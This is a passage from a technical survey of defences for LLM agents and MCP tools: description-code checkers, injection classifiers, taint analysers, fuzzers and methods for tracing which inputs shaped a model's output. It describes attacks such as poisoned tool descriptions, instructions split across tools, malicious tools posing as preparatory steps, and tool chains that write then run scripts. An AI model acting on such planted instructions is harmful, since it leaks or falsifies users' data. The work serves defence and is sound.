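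Nearly all the false alarms came from honest descriptions that overstated what the code did. Such descriptions are common, so this would be a nuisance in practice. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers and found a mismatch in 9.93 per cent of the tools and on 35 per cent of the servers. The most common kind, at 35.4 per cent of mismatches, was a description that listed functions the code didn't have. In another quarter, the description left out a side effect, such as a file search also uploading the user's query. Many mismatches probably have innocent causes, such as outdated documentation, so a mismatch is a reason to inspect a tool but doesn't prove an attack.

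Shi and colleagues built DCIChecker to check whether a tool's description matches its code. Language models tend to find whatever the question suggests, so the program asks one model whether the description and code are consistent, then asks separately whether they are inconsistent. If the answers conflict, it uses a third prompt to weigh the two explanations. On 400 tools that the researchers labelled by hand, the first question alone found only 47 per cent of the mismatches. The second found all of them, but about a fifth of its alarms were false. The full procedure had a precision of 96 per cent and a recall of 97.5 per cent.

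That recall is probably too high for tools in general. DCIChecker had flagged half of the 400 tools in the test set, but only about 11 per cent of all the tools it examined. Among the 200 it had passed, the researchers found 5 mismatches, or 2.5 per cent. If that share holds for all of the roughly 15,100 tools it passed, it missed about 380 mismatches and found about 1,830, a recall of around 83 per cent. That is still far higher than the recall of Agent Scan, a scanner built for another purpose, which flagged 50 of the 197 real mismatches in the same test set.

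### Replacing the description

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTDESC*, go a step further and discard the developer's description altogether. Their program, published in April 2026, writes a new one from the code in three stages:

1. It finds the function that the tool starts from, follows every call that function makes, and removes code that the tool can never reach. This matters because one server's tools often share code, and a model might otherwise credit a tool with functions that belong to another.
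2. It deletes the comments, shortens long names and removes promotional words from them, since an attacker could plant text there too. A language model then writes a description from what is left.
3. It turns each testable claim in the new description into a small task, has an agent carry out the task with the tool, and removes claims that turn out to be false.

In one case, the model wrote that a spreadsheet tool adds a missing equals sign to a formula. The third stage tested a formula without the sign and got an error, so the program corrected the description.

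Ye and colleagues tested the method on seven published poisonings by checking whether the attacker's wording survived. They couldn't measure a detection rate or false alarms in the usual sense, because the method doesn't classify tools as poisoned or safe. None of the new descriptions contained the harmful parts of the originals. Two of the seven originals contained no instructions and only oversold the tool, so a scanner looking for commands would probably miss them. The sample is small, however, and the researchers compared the texts without running the attacks against an agent.

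Rewriting a description rarely seems to make a legitimate tool harder to use, which would be the equivalent of a false alarm. The researchers gave an agent 208 tasks involving 52 tools from 12 servers. It completed 84.1 per cent with the original descriptions and 87.7 per cent with the new ones, averaged over the four models that wrote them. For each model, at most two tasks succeeded only with the original descriptions. The cheapest commercial model, Gemini 3 Flash, took 25.7 seconds and cost $0.013 per tool, so rewriting 20 descriptions would cost about 26 cents. Claude 4.5 Sonnet cost about eight times as much, while the open model gpt-oss-120b, which the researchers ran on their own server, involved no fees.

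Both this method and the one by Song and colleagues assume that the tool's code is harmless. If the code steals data and the description openly mentions this, a comparison would pass the tool because the two match. Malware scanners are needed to find such code.

### When the code is on a remote server

Neither method works if the tool runs on a remote server and the user can't read its code. This rules out a large share of tools. Ye and colleagues randomly sampled 20 servers written in the two languages their program supports, and had to drop eight because they were remote or required a paid account. Even if the operator publishes the source code, the user usually can't confirm that the server runs that version.

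The client can still scan a remote tool's description and store its hash. It can also call the tool with harmless inputs and check whether the results match the description, but this won't show what the server does with the data it receives. The official MCP documentation advises caution with remote servers, which in practice means deciding whether to trust the operator and limiting what the agent can send to them.

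### Screening what tools return

Tool results need a different check because most are new text with no approved hash to compare against, and they often come from web pages or emails with no code behind them. The usual check is a classifier, a model trained on examples of injections and harmless text. It scores each result, and the agent's operator blocks those that score above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but blocks more harmless text.

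False alarms are common because many classifiers in effect detect instructions, and harmless text often contains them. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a writing assistant that calls a grammar checker. The checker returns advice such as "use active voice for clarity", which is an instruction but also what the user wanted. Recipes, installation guides and emails from one's boss pose the same problem. A classifier that receives only the tool's result, without the user's request, may be unable to distinguish useful advice from an attempt to take over the task.

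Some classifiers also learn shortcuts from their training data. If most of the attacks contain certain words, the classifier may treat those words as a sign of attack and flag a news article about prompt injection. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) describes a remedy used in a detector called PIGuard, whose developers added harmless prompts containing such words to the training data. This makes PIGuard less dependent on vocabulary, but they didn't test it on types of attack missing from that data.

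Shire and Kim (2026) show in *PIDS-Bench* that a detector can do well on a standard test and still flag many harmless prompts. One of the seven detectors they tested had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) above 0.98 on data like its training data, but flagged about a third of a set of harmless, security-related prompts from public collections. They also tried every threshold for the three detectors they had trained themselves, and found none that kept the F1 score at 0.95 or more while flagging at most 10 per cent of these prompts.

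Training on more harmless but suspicious-looking examples nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts the researchers had assembled themselves, but not on prompts from public collections. Shire and Kim deliberately chose hard cases and tested prompts rather than tool results, so their one-third false alarm rate is not an estimate of the everyday rate. It does suggest that false alarms could be a problem for a security team whose agent reads incident reports all day.

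Jia and colleagues address the cause more directly by sorting text into three classes: instructions that conflict with the user's task, instructions that support it, and text without instructions. Their detector uses the model's attention values, which measure how strongly each token in the tool result draws on each token of the user's request. Conflicting instructions tend to draw on the request less. In each of the eight application areas tested, the detector missed at most 1 per cent of attacks and wrongly flagged at most 1 per cent of harmless tool results. Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 raised no false alarms but missed 70 to 100 per cent of attacks. The DataSentinel detector missed up to 31 per cent of attacks and wrongly flagged up to 48 per cent of harmless results, depending on the area.

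The detector would probably do worse in practice, because GPT-4o generated both the training and test examples, although it did nearly as well on tool results from an outside benchmark. A bigger obstacle is that it needs the model's internal attention values, which companies that offer models over the internet generally don't provide. The researchers tested it on open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

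Even a modest false-alarm rate becomes a problem when an agent reads many results. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports a rate of 5.7 per cent for a combination of defences, mostly on text such as technical documentation that describes system commands. If errors were independent, an agent that read 12 harmless results during a task would have about a 50 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. An operator who finds this intolerable will raise the classifier's threshold or switch it off, and either choice lets more attacks through.

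An attacker can also evade checks that read one text at a time by dividing instructions among several tools so that no single description or result looks harmful.

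## Testing agent code and tool sets before use

Splitting an attack across several texts may get it past a filter, but the agent still has to do something harmful, such as running a command or changing a database. Developers can look for ways this could happen before anyone uses the agent. In static analysis, a program reads the agent's code without running it and lists how an outsider's text could reach a dangerous operation. In dynamic testing, a program runs the agent on test requests and records what it does.

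### Following a model's output through the code

Suppose a company's assistant answers questions about sales. The model turns each question into a database query, and the code runs whatever query the model writes. Anyone who can influence what the model reads may be able to make it write a query that deletes the sales records.

Common code analysers miss this kind of flaw. CodeQL and Semgrep treat the text that a model returns as opaque and never mark it as a source, so they lose any flow that passes through the model, according to *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026). He, Wang and colleagues, in *TaintP2X* (2026), avoid the problem by starting the trace after the model call. Their program, also called TaintP2X, works in three stages:

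1. It finds the places where model output enters the code. It has a list of 49 interfaces from model providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and 48 from gateways, which are libraries such as LangChain that pass requests on to a model. Developers often wrap these in functions of their own, so a language model reads the surrounding code and adds the wrappers to the list.
2. It treats each model output as a source and follows the data forward. It also works backward from 236 sink functions, which do things like run code, query databases, open files or make network requests. Where the two traces meet, it checks for an unbroken path from source to sink.
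3. A language model reviews the paths. It discards those that no outsider can influence, and those on which the code properly checks the model's output before using it.

In the sales assistant, the path might look like this:

```
question → prompt → model call → query → run_report(query) → database
```

The trace starts at the model call. The code stores the model's answer in a variable called `query`, so TaintP2X marks that variable. The mark stays on the data when the code passes it to the function `run_report`, which sends it to the database. TaintP2X then records a path from source to sink.

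The review then checks what goes into the model's prompt and how the code handles the model's output. If the prompt is always "List last month's sales", no outsider can influence it, so TaintP2X drops the path. If the prompt includes a customer's question, TaintP2X keeps the path unless the code makes the resulting query safe before running it. Rejecting queries that contain either of two suspicious phrases wouldn't be enough, since harmful queries can be written in many other ways.

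Some checks that look adequate have gaps. He and colleagues describe a component for ComfyUI, a program for building AI workflows, that compared model-written code with a list of forbidden functions before running it. The list was incomplete, so the code could still write files on the user's machine. The coding agent gpt-engineer was supposed to confine the model's edits to one folder, but it checked each file path before working out which folder the path really led to.

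### How many vulnerabilities TaintP2X finds

In tests by He and colleagues, TaintP2X found 27 of 35 known vulnerabilities in open-source projects, a recall of 77.1 per cent. Two older programs, LLMSmith and AgentFuzz, found 17 and 7 of the same 35, respectively.

*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) presents LLMSmith, another static analyser. It looks for chains of function calls that start at a function app developers use and end at one that runs code. LLMSmith found 51 such chains in 11 frameworks in about 20 seconds, with a false positive rate of 13.7 per cent, and the team confirmed 20 vulnerabilities in those frameworks.

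TaintP2X's lead over LLMSmith comes almost entirely from covering more kinds of sink. Of the 22 cases that involved running code, TaintP2X found 18 and LLMSmith found 17. The other 13 cases involved databases, files or network requests, which LLMSmith couldn't analyse. TaintP2X found 9 of them.

AgentFuzz is a dynamic tester, so it has to run the program it tests, and it could do so in only 12 of the 35 cases. It found 7 of those 12, including two that TaintP2X missed. Its score of 7 out of 35 is therefore low mostly because old versions of other people's software are hard to set up, though that difficulty would also matter to a developer choosing a tester.

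The team then ran TaintP2X on 4,772 popular GitHub repositories. It reported 101 paths in 75 projects, and 74 of those paths ended in running code or commands. Developers have confirmed 7 of these vulnerabilities and fixed 5.

The team submitted only 40 of its reports, and maintainers confirmed 7. It held back others because someone had already published a warning, the harm would be minor, or the code was only a test or demonstration. The 33 unconfirmed submissions may still be right, since a maintainer who hasn't confirmed a report may be busy or may have abandoned the project. The confirmed reports make up 7 per cent of the total, but that isn't the share that were right. Dividing 7 by 40 doesn't give a precision figure either, because the team chose to submit reports in which it had high confidence.

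The team's own review of the reports, done to measure what each stage contributes, gives a better estimate. TaintP2X produced 263 reports without the final review by a language model, and 95 of them were right, a precision of 36 per cent. With the language model's review, it produced 114 reports and 78 were right, or 68 per cent. (The paper doesn't reconcile this total with the 101 paths.) Developers would still waste time on about one report in three.

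The review also discards real vulnerabilities. He and colleagues count 4 of these, but the number of correct reports fell from 95 to 78, which implies 17. Losing those 17 to remove 132 false alarms may be worthwhile for a small team with little time, but a bank would probably prefer to read all 263 reports.

Most of the remaining false alarms occurred because TaintP2X misidentified an ordinary function as a model call, flagged a sink that was harmless in the way the developer had used it, or missed a check that takes effect only when the program runs. It also misses some flows in code that loads or generates other code as it runs, and such code is common in agents. It supports only Python.

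### Static analysis of tools

TaintP2X analyses the program that calls the model, but the tools may have flaws of their own. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) describes an analyser for MCP servers that treats the arguments of each tool call as sources and follows them to sinks inside the server. For example, it catches a tool that puts a file name from the model straight into a system command.

Ordinary analysers often fail at the first step, finding where outside data enters. They recognise the usual patterns in web frameworks, but MCP servers register their tools in many different ways (*Unsafe by Flow*, 2026).

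Connections between tools are even harder to find, because they don't appear in the code. *Agent Smith in Action* gives the example of a server with one tool that writes files and another that runs commands. The second tool rejects dangerous commands, but it doesn't check the contents of files that a command runs. An attacker could use the first tool to save a malicious script and the second to run it. Neither tool's code calls the other. The model links them by calling one after the other, so an analyser that follows function calls finds no connection.

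The paper's scanner, SCAN-MCP, uses a language model to propose such links, then applies fixed rules to remove implausible ones. It produced 27,123 reports on 10,121 servers, and 31 per cent of them involved a chain of tools. The researchers checked 150 reports from 100 of the servers and reproduced 124 in a sandbox, including the 19 tool chains mentioned earlier. When they ran the last tool in each of those chains without the earlier ones, the harmful effect never occurred, so testing that tool alone would have missed the problem.

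### Guided search with AgentFuzz

Even a correct static analysis report does not show whether a model would ever produce the harmful output. A dynamic tester tries to trigger that output. The usual technique for ordinary software is fuzzing, in which a program generates many inputs, monitors the effect of each one, and varies the most promising ones.

Ordinary fuzzers, which change inputs at random and favour those that reach new branches of the code, work poorly on agents. Random changes to a sentence mostly produce nonsense. *VeriGrey* (2026) points out that reaching new branches is also a poor measure of how much of an agent's behaviour the fuzzer has covered, because that behaviour depends largely on the model.

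Liu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (2025), designed AgentFuzz to search with sentences instead. It works roughly like this:

1. Static analysis finds each sink in the agent's code and the functions that lead to it.
2. A language model reads the names of those functions, guesses what they are for, and writes an ordinary request that should make the agent use them.
3. AgentFuzz sends the request to the agent and records which functions run.
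4. It scores the request by how close it came to the sink, and picks the request with the highest score so far.
5. It rewrites that request, either to steer the agent towards the right tool or to satisfy a condition in the code. A tool might continue only if its input contains a certain word, for instance.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until a harmless test value reaches the sink, or until five minutes have passed.

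With the settings that the team used, the score in step 4 is

F = 0.5S + 0.5/x − (0.2a + 0.1b)

Here S is a language model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how well the functions that ran match the purpose of the functions leading to the sink, and x is the distance in the code from the sink to the nearest function that ran. The last two terms stop the search from getting stuck. In them, a is the number of times AgentFuzz has already picked this request, and b is the number of times it has picked any request aimed at the same chain of functions.

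Suppose one request has a rating of 8 and a distance of 4, and another, aimed at a different chain, has a rating of 5 and a distance of 1. Their scores are 4.125 and 3, so AgentFuzz picks the first request, even though the second got closer in the code. If it picks the first request four times without finding anything better, the penalty reaches 1.2, that request's score falls to 2.925, and AgentFuzz switches to the second.

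The rating seems to help. AgentFuzz found 34 vulnerabilities in the team's main test, compared with 27 without the rating and only 19 without the requests written in step 2.

The main test covered 20 popular open-source agents with 828 sinks. All 34 vulnerabilities AgentFuzz reported were real, and they affected 14 of the agents. Finding each one took about two hours of processor time on average. AgentFuzz produced no false alarms because it reports a vulnerability only after it detects the test value reaching a sink.

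Recall is harder to measure, because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities the 20 agents contain. The team inspected 83 of the sinks that AgentFuzz had passed as safe and found one real vulnerability. At that rate there would be about 10 among all 794, and AgentFuzz would have found roughly 78 per cent of the total. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on a single miss.

AgentFuzz missed this case because it tests one message at a time, while the agent stored text from one message and used it dangerously only after a second. For the same reason, it would miss many attacks that pass through an agent's memory.

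LLMSmith found 10 of the vulnerabilities in these agents and raised 332 false alarms. Its false-alarm rate was 97 per cent, compared with 13.7 per cent in its developers' own test. Most of the false alarms arose because it reported chains that no outsider could control, connected functions that don't call each other, or didn't recognise checks that the agents' developers had written. AgentFuzz also fell from best in its developers' test to worst in the one by He and colleagues. More than half of the cases in the later test were in LangChain or LlamaIndex, which are frameworks for building agents rather than finished agents that AgentFuzz could interact with. Any ranking of these programs depends heavily on which software the researchers chose to test.

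### Testing chains of tools

AgentFuzz targets one sink at a time. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to sequences of tools. It starts from a tool with a dangerous sink and works backward to other tools that could supply that tool's input, either directly or through a shared file or database. It then generates a request meant to make the agent call those tools in order.

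Agents often choose a different tool from the one intended, use the wrong file name or stop early, and a small change in the request can produce a different plan. ChainFuzzer's first version of the request worked for only 27 per cent of the chains. ChainFuzzer then compared each failed run with the intended sequence and revised the request, which raised the share to 95 per cent. Trying each chain only once would therefore have led a tester to wrongly dismiss most of them.

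ChainFuzzer confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 20 agent applications with 998 tools, and 302 of them (83 per cent) needed more than one tool. That share may be higher than in agents generally, because ChainFuzzer searches for multi-tool vulnerabilities.

### Testing tools beside a dishonest one

In the tests so far, the tools were trustworthy and the attacker controlled only some text. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when one tool in the set is malicious and has a false description of its role. If a tool is described as preparing the input for a financial news tool, for example, the model may well call it first.

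The team's program, Chord, takes a real tool and tests how easily another tool could interfere with it:

1. A language model writes example requests that require the real tool.
2. It then creates a test tool that claims to belong just before or just after the real one.
3. Chord gives both tools to a fresh agent and sends it a request. It does this five times, with a different request each time, and counts how often the agent calls the test tool in the intended place. If this happens fewer than three times, Chord can revise the test tool and start again.
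4. If the agent used the test tool at least once, Chord runs more rounds to find out whether the test tool can collect information from the task, and whether it can falsify the real tool's input or results.

In one run, the test tool replaced Netflix's stock symbol with Nike's, so the agent looked up the wrong company. If the agent had been trading shares, it might have bought the wrong ones.

Chord tested 66 tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex by pairing each with a test tool. The test tool entered the workflow with 50 of them (76 per cent), collected data in 48 cases (73 per cent) and falsified information in 45 (68 per cent). Once in the workflow, it could nearly always do further harm. The paper's introduction describes the last two percentages as shares of the 50 hijacked tools, but its table shows that they are shares of all 66.

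The real tools worked correctly, so these percentages don't mean that three-quarters of them have a bug. An attacker would still have to get a malicious tool into the agent's set, which the team argues is realistic because many repositories barely review tools and developers often import them in bundles. Description scanners may not help much, since the test tool's description reads like ordinary documentation. A detector that checked tool results for injections made almost no difference. In a test on ten of the tools, the agent called the test tool before the real one in 77 per cent of rounds with the detector and 78 per cent without it.

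### What static analysis and dynamic testing can see

Static analysis can find code paths that almost never run in ordinary use, such as a branch that runs only when a file is missing. It doesn't require an account, a working installation or any calls to the agent's model.

A dynamic test produces a specific request and a record of the result, which are much easier to act on than a list of possible paths. But it doesn't cover requests the tester didn't try. If Chord fails to hijack a tool, another test tool might still succeed, so the team describes its results as a lower bound.

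*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) compares static analysis and dynamic testing on nine deliberately vulnerable MCP servers. Its static analyser found both of the vulnerable Python servers but none of the seven written in JavaScript, while its dynamic test found all seven. The static analyser failed because it couldn't read JavaScript properly. A better parser might have changed the result, so the comparison doesn't clearly favour dynamic testing.

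Many developers would do best to use static analysis to decide what to test, then run dynamic tests. AgentFuzz, ChainFuzzer and VIPER-MCP all work this way. The combination still misses some of what static analysis misses, because the dynamic tests target only the sinks already found.

### Missing source code

TaintP2X can't analyse a tool on a remote server, and neither can the previous section's checks that read a tool's code. AgentFuzz also needs the code, both to find sinks and to monitor what happens inside the agent, and its developers had to add the monitoring to each agent by hand.

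Chord needs only a tool that it can run, but this requirement seriously limits what it can test. The team tested 66 of the 281 tools it collected, leaving out those that required a paid account or a complicated set-up such as an online shop. The results may not hold for the other 215, which probably include many of the tools businesses use.

### Changing models and random variation

A static report, like a map of tool combinations, stays valid when the developer switches to a new model, but dynamic results can become outdated. When Li and colleagues ran their LangChain test tools with three models, GPT-4o called the test tool before the real one in 75.2 per cent of rounds, GPT-OSS-120B in 57.9 per cent and Llama-4-Scout in 25.9 per cent.

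Llama-4-Scout often called tools in the wrong order or with invalid arguments, so many of the attacks failed along with its intended tasks. It had the lowest figure, but that doesn't mean it was more careful. A developer who replaced it with a more competent model might get a better assistant that was also easier to hijack.

Chord's main results and all of AgentFuzz's come from GPT-4o, which is now an old model. As the previous section described, some newer models refuse most poisoned descriptions, but the WebMCP results there suggest that they may still pick a malicious tool that merely sounds useful. Chord's 76 per cent could therefore be too high or too low for a current model.

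Model refusals can also hide flaws in the code. Of the 34 vulnerabilities that AgentFuzz found, the researchers could exploit 14 only after bypassing the model's instructions or safety training. A test that stopped at the first refusal would have missed these flaws, and they would have remained in the code when the agent moved to another model.

The results also vary from run to run with the same model. Chord counts a tool as vulnerable if the attack works in at least one of five rounds. If an attack works 20 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one success in five independent rounds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent, so the tool would still pass 33 per cent of the time.

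For this reason, a clean result from a few rounds is weak evidence of safety. An attack that fails five times in a row could still work up to 45 per cent of the time, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To bring that limit below 5 per cent, a tester would need to see 59 failures in a row for each attack on each model. Even a 5 per cent success rate is high for an agent that reads hundreds of emails a day.

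However, Chord's low threshold doesn't explain most of its hijackings. More than half of the hijacked LangChain tools were hijacked in all five rounds when the test tool was presented as a preparatory step. The results on falsified information are weaker because about half of the affected tools failed in only one round of five.

Static analysis has less of this problem, but TaintP2X still has some of it because it uses a language model to choose which paths to discard. When He and colleagues replaced that model with others, the decisions agreed a little over 91 per cent of the time, so two developers who scan the same code with different models could get somewhat different lists.

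Both approaches are most useful when the dangerous path shouldn't exist. The developer of the sales assistant can make the database account read-only, which removes most of the problem. But an assistant that reads web pages and sends email needs a path from the model to the email tool. Static analysis will report that path every time, and a dynamic test can show that one planted page causes a leak but can't rule out leaks from other pages. Catching a leak through a path the agent needs requires finding out which of the texts it read influenced a particular email.

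## Estimating which inputs shaped a model's output

To label an email written by an assistant, a taint tracker must identify which texts in the assistant's context shaped the email. In an ordinary program, the tracker can trace data through the code. When a function's code is missing or too slow to analyse, the tracker uses a data-flow summary, which lists the arguments that reach the function's result.

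A tracker cannot trace inputs through a model call by following code. It also cannot rely on one summary of how inputs affect the output, because a model may use an input in one prompt and ignore it in another. It therefore needs either a blanket rule for all calls or a separate estimate for each one.

### Merging all the labels or none

The cautious rule, conservative merge, gives a model's output the labels of everything the model read. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) applies it even to the tool descriptions in the context, but says the rule "may be overly conservative". *SPA* (2026), which checks an agent's plan before running it, still uses the rule for each model step, and *Flowsh* (2026), a shell in which agents run commands, uses it for each command. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), tracking labels through a model is still an open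 problem, and designers cannot yet assume anything better than conservative merge.

The opposite rule, the default in ordinary code analysers, treats the model call as opaque and passes no labels through it. This avoids false alarms at the call but misses every data flow through the model, including flows from the attacker's input.

*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much conservative merge over-reports, using 4,918 inputs from model calls in open-source programs and running the calls on four small models. An input is one piece of text that the program inserts into the prompt, such as a question or a retrieved document. It reaches the output if the output copies or transforms it, or if it determines something about the output, such as a decision or a number. Between 12 and 14 per cent of the inputs didn't reach the output. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* found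 that only 7.0 per cent didn't in an older collection.

Conservative merge is therefore right about most inputs. But an agent's later calls read the outputs of its earlier ones, so the wrong labels accumulate. This label creep can eventually block ordinary work.

### Asking another model

The simplest estimator is a second language model that reads the prompt and the output and judges which inputs shaped the output. It needs only the text, so it works with any agent.

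PRISM, the method in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, has three models from different companies each give every input one or more of 25 labels, such as "translation", "binary decision" or "ignored". The models first work separately, then see each other's reasons for up to three rounds, and PRISM keeps any label that at least two of them support. Four of the labels mean that the input had no effect, because the model that produced the output ignored it, refused the request, or lacked the necessary context or abilities. PRISM drops an input only if all its labels are among those four, so it treats unclear cases as having affected the output.

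The three models agreed fairly well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.77 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). With two human labellers included, it was 0.72. The researchers then tested PRISM on 353 pairs, each with an input and a dangerous operation from the same program. PRISM achieved an F1 score of up to 81.7 per cent, compared with 47.5 per cent for assuming that every input reached the operation.

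Most of this improvement probably came from PRISM's second step rather than from the labels. In that step, another model traces the output through the program's code to the dangerous operation. Only 26 of the 243 pairs without a real flow had the label "ignored", even though it is by far the most common of the four labels.

Labelling every call is also slow and expensive. Xu and colleagues measured about 13 seconds and $0.041 per input for each labelling model. An agent that makes 20 calls with 10 inputs each would need 200 judgements, costing about $8 with one labelling model or $25 with three. A small model would be cheaper, but when the team tried Qwen3-8B, it output "yes" for almost 99 per cent of inputs, which is almost the same as conservative merge. The labelling model also receives any planted instructions, which could influence its output.

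### Hiding text that the next step doesn't need

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, make the estimate before the agent acts. The developer first divides the agent's history into labelled regions and writes a policy stating which labels each tool accepts. Before each step, the program, also called RTBAS, does the following:

1. A screener picks out the regions that matter for the next action.
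2. RTBAS merges the labels of those regions.
3. It hides every region with a more restrictive label than the merged one.
4. The agent's model chooses its next tool call from the text that remains. If the merged label breaks the tool's policy, RTBAS asks the user for confirmation.

Suppose the user asks for a calendar entry while an untrusted web page is still in the history. If the screener selects only the user's request, RTBAS hides the page, so instructions on it cannot affect the call. If the user wanted an entry based on the page, this selection would be a mistake, but it would spoil the task rather than allow an attack. If the screener selects a different untrusted page, the first page stays visible, but the merged label is already "untrusted".

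Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. The first is a model judge, which needs only text. GPT-4o reads the history with a marker around each region and lists the regions that matter. The second screener, like the detector by Jia and colleagues, uses attention values. It multiplies each value by a gradient that shows how strongly the output depends on that value, then passes the results to a small neural network that decides which regions the output used. If the agent's model is closed, a small open model reads the text instead. The researchers trained the network on 40 test cases, and its accuracy was about 81 per cent on held-out data.

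In 629 attack tests from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents with tools for jobs such as banking and travel, RTBAS blocked every attack that broke the policy. One other attack succeeded because the planted text was in a region labelled as trusted. Under attack, the agent completed at most 3 per cent fewer tasks than it did without a defence. Without an attack, it completed 7.4 per cent fewer with the attention screener and 10 per cent fewer with the judge. The agent did worst on tasks in the chat program Slack, where it completed 33 per cent with the screener and 22 per cent with the judge. Many of these tasks require it to act on untrusted web pages, and the test skipped every suspicious call instead of asking a user.

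The judge also did better in a separate test of privacy leaks. It correctly identified exactly which kinds of private data a tool call used in 70 per cent of cases. The attention screener did so in 57 per cent, which was no better than assuming that the call used everything. Either screener roughly doubled the agent's running time and cost.

### Removing an input

Another way to estimate an input's influence is to remove it, run the model again, and see how much less likely the original output becomes. This requires the probabilities the model assigns to each token, which many providers don't fully reveal. Replacing the input with different text works similarly.

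*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* describes a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that finds the inputs that influenced a response, then generates the response again from those inputs alone. The new response can safely carry only those inputs' labels. The search is slow. Zhong and colleagues estimate that it takes 16 to 64 extra model calls in a system with four to six label levels.

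Removal also fails when the prompt contains the same information twice. If an address is in both an email and a calendar entry, the model can still copy it from one when the tester removes the other. Each input then appears to have no effect, even though the address came from one of them.

Xu and colleagues tested this by adding two more copies of an input to the prompt. They measured AUROC, the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen true flow a higher score than a randomly chosen unused input (50 per cent is no better than guessing). The AUROC for removal fell from 93 to 97 per cent without the copies to between 54 and 69 per cent with them.

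Replacing an input can also hide its influence when the substitute leads to the same output. For example, if a model sorts customer complaints into "urgent" and "not urgent", swapping one urgent complaint for another leaves the answer unchanged, although the complaint determined it.

### Measuring the effect of small changes

Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, change an input slightly instead of removing it. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. Their method, also called GIF, estimates how much the probabilities of the next token would shift if someone nudged the numbers for a particular input. It expresses the flow as

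½ log det(I + τM), where M = JᵀWᵀFWJ

Here τ is the size of the random nudges, I is the identity matrix, det is the determinant, and ᵀ marks a transposed matrix. J describes how the nudges change the model's internal state, and W turns that state into a score for each possible next token. F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how changes in those scores affect the next-token probabilities. Computing M in full would be too slow, so the program estimates the sum of its diagonal entries, which is enough to rank the inputs.

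In one example, an agent screens job applicants, and a CV contains a planted instruction to hire the candidate at a high salary. GIF estimates that 82 bits flowed into the agent's recommendation from the planted instruction, 27 from the employer's hiring criteria and 16 from the rest of the text.

A computer-checked proof shows that GIF doesn't underestimate the flow as the nudges shrink towards zero. But the proof doesn't cover large changes, such as an attacker replacing "reject" with "hire".

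This matters most when the model is confident. Suppose the next token can only be "yes" or "no", and "yes" has probability p. Every entry of F has magnitude p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only 0.0099 when p is 0.99. The measured flow can shrink by a factor of 25 just because the model is more confident. The input may still have determined the answer, as when a clearly urgent complaint produces a confident "urgent". Methods that use ordinary gradients have the same problem.

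Xu and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B assigned less than 1 per cent of the probability to other tokens for one in five of its outputs. On the most confident fifth of outputs, GIF's AUROC was between 62 and 75 per cent.

GIF did much better in its developers' tests than in another team's. On the AgentDojo benchmark, its developers, Štorek and colleagues, checked whether planted text was among the 50 tokens that most influenced a tool call. This check separated successful attacks from other runs with an average AUROC of 91 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for RTBAS's attention screener. When Xu and colleagues used GIF to detect attacks on a Qwen3-8B agent in the same benchmark, its AUROC was at most 74 per cent. The two teams scored information flow differently, and each wrote its own version of its rivals' methods, so neither result establishes how well GIF works.

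GIF needs a model's weights and several forward and backward passes through it, but the model doesn't have to be the agent's own. Štorek and colleagues used a model with 0.6 billion parameters to analyse runs by one about 200 times larger, and the F1 score for detecting attacks changed by at most 0.7 points. GIF can also reduce the number of tokens a model judge uses by selecting the text the judge reads. On AgentDojo, a judge that saw only the most influential passage used about a third as many tokens as one that read the whole run, with similar accuracy.

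### How information moves between tokens

Xu and colleagues base their program, also called Sightline, on attention alone. A transformer, the design behind most language models, keeps a list of numbers for each token and updates it in a series of layers. Most steps in a layer work on each token separately, and only attention moves information between tokens. In attention, a component called a head builds a weighted mix of the numbers at a token's own position and earlier ones. So if an address on a web page ends up in an email, attention must have carried it there.

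Sightline measures how much attention the output pays to each input. For one head, this "reading mass" is

mₜ(S) = Σ aₜᵢ, summed over every token i in S

where S is the input, t is a position at which the model is about to write a token of the output, and aₜᵢ is the weight that the head gives to token i when it works on position t. The weights from each position add up to 1. If an input has three tokens with weights of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.02, its reading mass is 0.17.

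The team proved that these weights limit how much one position can affect another. For a single head, the limit is

‖∂oₜ/∂hₛ‖ ≤ aₜₛcₜₛ

In this formula, hₛ is the list of numbers at an earlier position s, and oₜ is what the head adds at position t. The left side is the most oₜ can change per unit of a very small change in hₛ. On the right, aₜₛ is the attention weight from t to s, and cₜₛ depends on the head's weights and on the text at the two positions. If cₜₛ is 5 and the attention weight is 0.02, oₜ changes by at most 0.1 per unit of change in hₛ. If the attention weight is zero, oₜ doesn't change.

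An input can also travel through several positions and layers. To cover this, the proof gives each position j a number θⱼ, which limits how much a small change in the input can affect that position. At the start, θⱼ is 1 for the input's own tokens and 0 for all others. Each layer then replaces it with

Λⱼθⱼ + ρⱼ Σ aⱼᵢcⱼᵢθᵢ, summed over all heads and all earlier positions i

The first term is what the position already held, and Λⱼ limits how much the layer can amplify it. The second is what arrives from other positions through attention, and ρⱼ limits how much the rest of the layer can amplify that. This is like ordinary taint tracking, except that the mark has a strength, which each attention weight scales.

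The proof rules out a flow from an input to the output only if no attention leads from one to the other. In practice, every input gets at least a little attention, so the proof alone never rules out a flow.

### Telling use from attention

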